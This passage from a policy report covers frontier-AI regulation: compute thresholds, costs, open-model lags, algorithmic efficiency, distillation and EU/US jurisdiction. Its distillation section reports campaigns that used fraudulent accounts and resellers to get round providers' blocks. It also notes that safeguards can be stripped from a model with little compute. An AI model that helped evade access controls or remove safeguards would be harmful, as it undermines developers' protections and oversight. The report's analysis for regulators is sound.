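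Ineffable Intelligence, another newcomer, agreed in June 2026 to use a large cluster of Nvidia's newest chips at Google Cloud. The forecasting company FutureSearch expects Ineffable to have about 0.12 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028 if it stays independent. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

With chips as efficient as OpenAI's in 2025, 0.12 gigawatts would power the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than a third of them. Ineffable could therefore train several models above 10^26 FLOP while staying far behind the largest run. Entrants like Ineffable are a good reason to expect more developers above the fixed thresholds, even if the group at the top stays the same size.

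### The cost of staying near the top

At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. Staying near the leader is harder because the price rises every year. A tenth of Grok 4's training compute would cost about $70 million. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, so keeping the same relative position would cost between $280 million and $860 million two years later. These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other research instead.

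The leaders' budgets are growing at a similar pace. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A challenger without a rich parent company has to fund such spending from revenue or investors. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

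A new developer with enough money may still be unable to get chips. Akimitsu finds that concentration rises steeply further up the supply chain. Three companies make essentially all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and one company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Akimitsu argues that the main danger at such points is losing access to the input, since it makes up too small a share of the final cost for its price to matter much. A new developer could therefore be hindered more by suppliers serving other customers first than by higher prices.

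The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the leaders' demand for them. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If its fleet kept quadrupling each year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, a share of 12.5% would become 20% after one year and 32% after two. Other developers would have a smaller share of the total, although the total would be much larger.

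New developers can still enter despite that squeeze. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest, at least seven million H100 equivalents on these estimates, could in principle carry out some 200 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. But most of those chips are in use for other work, and a few companies own much of the capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. A newcomer often has to rent from one of them, as Ineffable does from Google, and so depends on a company that may also be a competitor.

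### Mergers and exits

Developers also leave the frontier, but running totals don't fall when they do. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning named Inflection as one of the newcomers to the frontier, although Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Inflection still accounts for two of the 33 models on Epoch's list.

A larger company can hire a start-up's staff without buying the company, a deal known as an *acqui-hire*. FutureSearch puts the chance that this happens to Ineffable by 2028 at about 25%. If ten similar start-ups in the news each faced the same risk, on average two or three would lose their staff this way by then. Seven or eight would remain as competitors, or fewer if some ran out of money.

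Other changes are harder to classify. SpaceX has taken over xAI and, Epoch AI reports, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceXAI still trains its own models, so the number of developers hasn't changed, but two of the other four now use some of the chips that could have supported a fifth competitor. If a developer stopped training models and only rented out its computing capacity, the number of developers would fall even though the company was still in business.

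If a start-up closes after publishing a model's weights, people can keep using the model, but the regulator no longer has a developer to question about the model's training or hold to a safety framework.

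## How quickly do followers catch up, and by what means?

The number of developers training with nearly as much compute as the leaders is a poor guide to how many can match the leaders' models. Followers often reach a capability with a small fraction of the compute the leaders used. The time they take to catch up is the adaptation buffer, during which defenders can prepare.

### Measured lags

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, because followers publish many of the best open-weight models and anyone can test them. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

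Epoch's Capabilities Index puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the real scores, which in the paper came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

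To measure the lag, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the earlier leader in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher than the earlier leader, the average lag grew to six months.

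The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

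AISI also tested whether the models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks without help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the leading models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep working through a long task.

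Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two later measurements, one of them based on photographs of furniture assembly.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
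| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The general lag grew slightly, while AISI's hacking lag shrank and Epoch's latest hacking figure is back at the upper end of AISI's range.

The leading developers are only months apart. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within roughly 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the tenth model was about four months behind the first.

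### Why the real gap may be longer or shorter

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared these with private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that factor applied to Epoch's general figure of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months.

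The lag also varies widely around the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

Leaders sometimes hold back their best models, so release dates can understate their lead. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower releases an equally good one in August. The measured lag is four months, but the leader has had the ability for seven. Epoch can't include a model without enough public test results, so a restricted one like Claude Mythos Preview may be left out.

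Other errors make followers look weaker than they are. Testers who use private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can lower a model's score. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can adapt them for months.

A new jump at the frontier can also make an old average misleading. AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month lag was not a forecast of how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest advances it had seen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in later British and American government tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the American leaders on offensive hacking. Four months is a reasonable estimate for general ability, but a regulator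 planning for a particular danger needs a measurement specific to that danger.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability first reached with C FLOP needs C/g^t after t years. The requirement drops below a threshold T after ln(C/T)/ln g years. For C = 5 × 10^26, about the size of the largest known training run, and T = 10^26, this takes ln 5/ln g years.

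| Yearly reduction (g) | Time until the capability needs less than 10^26 FLOP | Time until it needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6 | 11 months | 26 months |
| 16 | 7 months | 17 months |
| 60 | 5 months | 11 months |

The lowest rate comes from an earlier paper led by Ho, which covers only the main training runs of models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that put the reduction at around three- or fourfold a year.

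Ho and colleagues' newer estimate of six starts from a linear relationship between capability (C) and the logarithm of training compute (F), C = k ln F + b. They compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At constant capability, ln F can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which divides the compute needed by e^1.77, or about 6. The estimate depends heavily on k, and Meta's three model families gave results from 1 to 50.

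The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on a general index, its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that each set a new low for the compute used to reach that score. The compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a subjectively weighted average. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

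Some of the lines are based on two or three models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a reduction of about twofold a year at one score and nearly 30,000-fold at another. A critic in the discussion below it objected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which made later models look efficient. The author removed both, and the average yearly reduction fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still forecast a reduction of nearly 13-fold over the following year on this measure.

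The estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models and measured how fast the leaders' methods improve. MIRI included distillation and later training because it wanted to measure how fast others catch up. That makes MIRI's estimate more relevant to a regulator worried about followers, though it is less reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. At 10 times a year, a follower would need about eight months to get below 10^26 FLOP.

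Under the formula, better methods help a small developer as much as a large one, which may be wrong. Epoch describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work best at large scale, a follower with a small training run will gain less from them.

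The starting point can matter more than the rate. The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the calculation above is Grok 4. GPT-5, released four weeks later, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index but used only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's speculative estimate. On those estimates, matching Grok 4 took less than 10^26 FLOP within a month, because another leading developer had used compute much more efficiently.

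### Distillation

A follower can also write prompts, collect a better model's answers and train its own model on them. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls the model that gives the answers the teacher and the one trained on them the student. Leading companies do this with their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash series.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more elaborate uses. A follower can have the teacher grade the student's answers and train the student to earn higher grades. It can also ask the teacher for tens of thousands of practice tasks. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces examples of step-by-step reasoning in bulk.

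Distillation can save a lot of compute. According to Epoch, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. At the same ratio, a student of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. DistilBERT is small and old, so the ratio may not hold for current models, but it shows how a follower could get below a compute threshold without waiting for algorithms to improve. New York removed the clause that would have covered distilled models.

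Distillation transfers skills that appear in the teacher model's answers, but not its weights or the methods behind it. Toner stresses that a follower can't "steal" a whole model this way. The follower still needs a base model, chips and engineers. Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a White House memo by science adviser Michael Kratsios warns that distilled products may appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks.

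Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, so a follower can copy only what the leader's model will answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. A plausible reason is that the American companies' services refuse many requests for working attacks, which leaves few good examples to copy. A follower that relies on distillation would also fall further behind if leaders kept their best models private.

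In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers and said it had detected new methods for evading its defences (Taipei Times (2026)). Anthropic published figures 11 days later.

| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
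| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. It said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through resellers that replaced each blocked account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

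Later claims are larger. On 8 September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic then named seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Hacker News.

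The accused companies have said little in reply. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models* reported that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported that DeepSeek had still not commented publicly on the memo when Anthropic's allegations appeared. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text.

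Outsiders can't check the records behind the allegations, and both accusers compete with the accused. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Toner, who has no such commercial interest, finds the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong. But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and credits their engineers with real innovation. Nor can anyone tell how much distillation helps from the number of exchanges alone, because a model may learn more from 100,000 well-chosen reasoning examples than from millions of routine ones.

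### Reasoning training and inference-time compute

A developer can also improve a model after its main training run. In *reasoning training*, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The trained model works through a problem before it replies, which takes extra *inference-time compute*, the compute used to run it.

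On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, although GPT-4.5 was one of the largest models of its time. Every model that advanced the frontier on this scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues also found that progress nearly doubled in speed starting in April 2024. Because that was several months before the first reasoning models appeared, reasoning training can't fully explain the speedup. Their method for detecting such changes also raises many false alarms.

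Reasoning training is useful to followers because they can apply it to a model they already have, including someone else's open-weight model. Once leaders have shown that a technique works, followers also waste less effort on alternatives.

Inference-time compute moves part of the cost from the developer to the user. A company that runs a model millions of times a day will notice the extra expense, but an attacker who needs only one success may not. In AISI's long hacking tests, a full run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices. A hundred runs with the most expensive of these would cost about $8,500, so the price of inference is a weak barrier against this kind of misuse.

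### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek's models show all three routes at work. The table uses Epoch's estimates of training compute and its index scores, where available.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, for comparison | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
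| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | not available |

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the training at about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The company later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. The $5.6 million figure is plausible, since V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $4.6 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for K.

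But these figures cover only the computing for particular training runs. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments with algorithms and data. The figures also omit salaries and the purchase of the company's chips, and the R1 figure omits the cost of V3, on which R1 depends. A new company with $6 million therefore could not have repeated the project.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 led many observers to conclude that frontier AI no longer needed so much computing power. Liu writes that the release also raised doubts about American export controls. Other observers concluded that DeepSeek had copied other models. OpenAI soon said it was reviewing evidence of distillation, and Mahmood, a witness before the House committee, later testified that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1.

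V3 was less surprising than the reaction to it. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, used less than a sixth of the compute, and scored higher. Just matching GPT-4 with that much compute would have required efficiency to improve about threefold a year, the lowest of the estimates above. V3 did somewhat better than that, but it didn't need a secret breakthrough or a stolen model.

R1 owes more to reasoning training. The updated version scored nine points above V3 with about a fifth more compute. It matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released three months earlier, which Epoch thinks used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Distillation may have contributed, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't show whether it did, because the company gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and published its findings a year after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek also accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February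 figures.

The later models weaken the claim that compute had stopped mattering. V4-Pro used almost three times as much compute as V3, and AISI still found it well behind the leaders on long attacks. But on short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task to run, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is also 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a difference much smaller than the likely error in the estimate. Epoch estimates that two other strong Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, used 5.8 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the estimates are right, all three models used less than a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and the EU's heavier duties would apply to them only if the EU designated them.

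## Can regulators tell who has built a frontier model?

DeepSeek knows whether V4-Pro passed the EU's threshold, but outsiders can't tell because their estimates are too rough. Most frontier laws avoid this problem by relying on the developer to do the calculation and report the result.

The EU gives the most detailed instructions. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the developer should keep checking it for as long as it works on the model. If the estimate is above that threshold, the developer must report it and explain how it was calculated. The developer may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore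 have passed the threshold without knowing it, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25.

The Commission can demand information from a developer and test its models. Since August 2026 it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are useful against a company the Commission already suspects, but officials need a complaint, a leak or their own estimate to suspect a company that hasn't reported.

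### Estimating compute from outside

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training data, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × P × D operations.

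An outsider who knows the hardware can instead estimate training compute as a compute provider would, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. This share is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

Suppose a developer announces a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A journalist then learns that the developer used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 70 days. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. The second method therefore gives 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of full speed and 4.8 × 10^25 at 50%, a range that includes the first estimate.

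Outsiders rarely know this much. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three confidence levels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| What the estimate is based on | 90% range | Range for an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Published details, with at most small assumptions | Within a factor of 3 | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Details with important ambiguities | Within a factor of 10 | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^26 |
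| Mostly guesses about chips and training time | Within a factor of 31 | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^27 |

At the highest level of confidence, the model is clearly above the EU's threshold but could still be above or below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California and New York use. At the other two levels, it could be above or below either threshold.

Epoch AI puts its estimate for GPT-4 in the least certain group because it depends on second-hand reports. The label may overstate the uncertainty about compute, since Epoch bases it on whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data it knows least about. Claude Opus 4 is in the same group, but Epoch gives a narrower range for its compute, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which still includes the state threshold.

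The formula also assumes a *dense* model, which uses every parameter for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Epoch estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 30 trillion tokens of training data. Putting all 1.04 trillion parameters into the formula would give 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU and state thresholds, although the model is probably below both.

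Developers of closed models usually publish too little information for either method to work. No public compute estimate appears to exist for any closed frontier model released in 2026, so a regulator who receives a developer's figure has no independent estimate to compare it with.

### Models used only inside a company

An unreleased model is harder still to assess because outsiders can't test it. They may not even know that it exists.

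The EU's duties apply to models on the market. The European Commission counts a model used internally as on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. The duties would probably cover a company that used an unreleased model to run a service it sells, but not a laboratory that used its best model only to help develop the next one.

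L, the hypothetical start-up with no product, already counts as a frontier developer in California. But it has deployed nothing and lacks the revenue that would trigger the heavier duties, so it could comply fully without telling the state anything unless it had a serious incident.

Learning how many chips L uses would help a regulator only a little, because developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At the chip speed assumed earlier for K, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is enough for four runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or a thousand experiments of 10^24 FLOP that would not bring L under the law. A regulator could use the chip count to estimate the largest run L could have carried out, but would have to ask L how it actually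 used the chips.

### Training shared between companies

The European Commission counts all the compute used to train a model, even if several companies split the work. If two partners each train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and merge the weights, the merged model has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that markets a model as its own is the provider even if another company built it. The Commission says the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

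State laws are more open to dispute because they apply to whoever trained the model. If two unaffiliated companies each contributed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to the same model, each could say that its training stayed below the 10^26 threshold. The regulator would need records from both to see that the total was 1.2 × 10^26, and would then have to decide which of them was the developer.

Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, combining the two companies' data and methods. At that point, SpaceX had only a right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, as OpenAI noted in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026). Because the companies are now affiliates, the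 California and New York laws require them to add their revenues together, a requirement that does not apply to partners that remain separate.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts an existing model. *Reinforcement learning* rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, as in reasoning training. Both add compute after the main training run. The European Commission wants developers to count this compute and has a fairly specific list of what to include.

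| Counts towards the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| The main run and later training | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private training data, including examples the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds on | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| | Failed experiments whose results the developer throws away |

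Because of the exemption for teacher models, a developer that trains on answers from a competitor's model can leave the enormous run that trained that model out of its compute total. If the answers aren't public, the developer should still count the operations the model performed to write them, but it would have to guess how many parameters the model uses.

Further training can also move a model over the threshold after its release, because the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the threshold after five months if its developer added 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month. Outsiders might notice only somewhat better answers.

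The compute used for reinforcement learning is especially hard to estimate because the model generates many attempts that never appear in a published count of training data. An outsider who applies the formula only to the main run will miss this compute, which, judging by Cursor's models, can be most of the total.

### Models built on another company's weights

Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model, in March 2026. After users noticed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers chose Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, publicly congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor's use of the model was part of an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement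 reproduced by Willison (2026).

Under the Commission's existing guideline, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model.

A company that modifies a model originally trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider if it adds more than 10^25 FLOP. If the original is classified as a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the company has to notify the Commission. The company's ordinary documentation duties cover only its changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

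A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate how much compute the original used. The line is then one third of a legal threshold:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, which is one third of 10^25
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't, which is one third of the 10^23 that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models

A modification using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore make the company a provider if it didn't know the original model's training compute, but not if it knew that the figure was 3 × 10^25. The company also needs to know whether the original is a systemic-risk model to choose between the two fallbacks. It could check this on a public list of such models, but the EU has not published one.

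Composer 2 is far above the one-third threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. A Cursor executive told users that about a quarter of the model's total compute came from the base model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original, or about nine times the threshold. This calculation uses shares of the total, so it doesn't depend on Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, but outsiders can't check the executive's figure.

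Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, Composer 2 used about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold, although Kimi K2.5 was below it. The Decoder reports that Cursor's own training took 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which starts from the same weights. That implies a total of about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor says the model it is training with SpaceXAI will use ten times as much compute, which would put it near 4 × 10^26 FLOP and above the state threshold.

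These totals don't prove that Cursor is subject to the EU's heavier duties. Epoch's estimate could be too high, and Cursor could argue that a model specialised in coding isn't general-purpose. But the Commission's examples of models too narrow to count include ones that only transcribe speech or play chess, while Composer 2 can answer questions, write plans and search the web as well as write code.

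When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to meet its criterion. Composer 2 appeared eight months later. Developers that have never trained a model from scratch can therefore belong on a regulator's list, and counting only the companies that built the original models would leave them out.

The one-third rule can also miss important modifications. If the original model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a company could modify it with another 1.6 × 10^26, more than California's threshold, and stay below one-third. As Ball pointed out, someone can often remove a model's safeguards with very little compute. The guideline is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that such a change matters, but it would first have to learn of the change.

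### The largest projects are hard to hide

Supporters of frontier rules can reply that outsiders already know who runs the biggest projects. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute of the five leading developers, even though some mainly rent their chips. Companies at that scale also need investors, electricity and customers, so they would be hard to hide.

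How far this reply applies depends on the size of the training run. The table assumes a 90-day run at the chip speed used earlier. Epoch AI puts the power draw of a server with eight H100 chips at 10.2 kilowatts, plus about 8% for cooling and other overheads.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 44 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 (about the size of Grok 4's) | 161,000 | 221 megawatts |
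| 2.5 × 10^27 | 804,000 | 1,100 megawatts |

A project that needs hundreds of megawatts is hard to conceal, at least for a company that has to raise money and sign supply contracts. But a training run of 10^25 FLOP could fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre, and a developer could spread a run of 10^26 FLOP over a year using about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts.

The reply therefore holds for the five companies that Epoch tracks and for other private developers of similar size. It is much weaker for followers, for companies that modify open-weight models and for state laboratories, which don't need to attract investors or customers. Even for the largest companies, it establishes who they are but not which of their models passed a threshold. That is enough for a rule based on a company's total AI spending, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's, but regulators applying a rule based on individual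 models still need the developer's own figures.

A regulator watching for giant data centres could easily have overlooked Cursor. On the estimates above, Cursor's own work on Composer 2 took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which 5,600 rented H100s could perform in 90 days.

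## Can the rules reach foreign, open-weight and state developers?

Once a regulator knows who built a model, it must still ask whether the law is written to cover that developer (*prescriptive jurisdiction*) and whether officials can make the developer obey (*enforcement jurisdiction*). A legislature can define a law's scope broadly enough to cover developers anywhere in the world, but the power to enforce it mostly ends at the border, because courts seldom collect fines for a foreign regulator.

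N, the hypothetical developer outside the EU and the United States, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on rented American chips and published the weights on Hugging Face. That is enough compute to fall under the AI Act's heavier duties and the US state laws. But N has no office, staff or bank account in either place, so officials have nothing to seize if it ignores a fine.

### When a model is on the EU market

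The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces the definition, which requires a first supply for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. N therefore can't avoid the Act just by giving its weights away, though it could argue that it published them as research rather than as a commercial activity.

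The European Commission counts downloads, as well as cloud services and APIs, as ways of providing a model in the EU. According to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, uploading a model to a public hub for direct download is enough. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the uploader remains the provider even if another company runs the hub. On this reading, N became a provider in the EU when it uploaded its files to Hugging Face.

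It is less clear whether the Act applies if N posts the weights only on a Chinese-language site with servers in China. Anyone in Paris can download them, so N has arguably supplied them in the EU. N's lawyers would probably cite *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a trademark case in which the Court of Justice held that a website doesn't target consumers in a territory merely because they can open it. That defence would be fairly strong if N had no European customers and wrote its documentation only in Chinese, but weak if N advertised the model's ability in French and took payment in euros. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the point, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls the guidance on what counts as placing a model on the market useful but not sufficient in itself.

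A developer can also exclude Europe explicitly, as Tencent has done in its licences for several Hunyuan models. This can move the legal duties to someone else. Suppose N supplies its model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. Freshfields, another law firm, writes that N is generally the model's provider in such a case. If N clearly excluded that use, the Singaporean firm becomes the provider instead and is responsible for a model it didn't train and may know little about. People in the EU can still download the weights, even if the licence excludes them.

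### Open weights and the authorised representative

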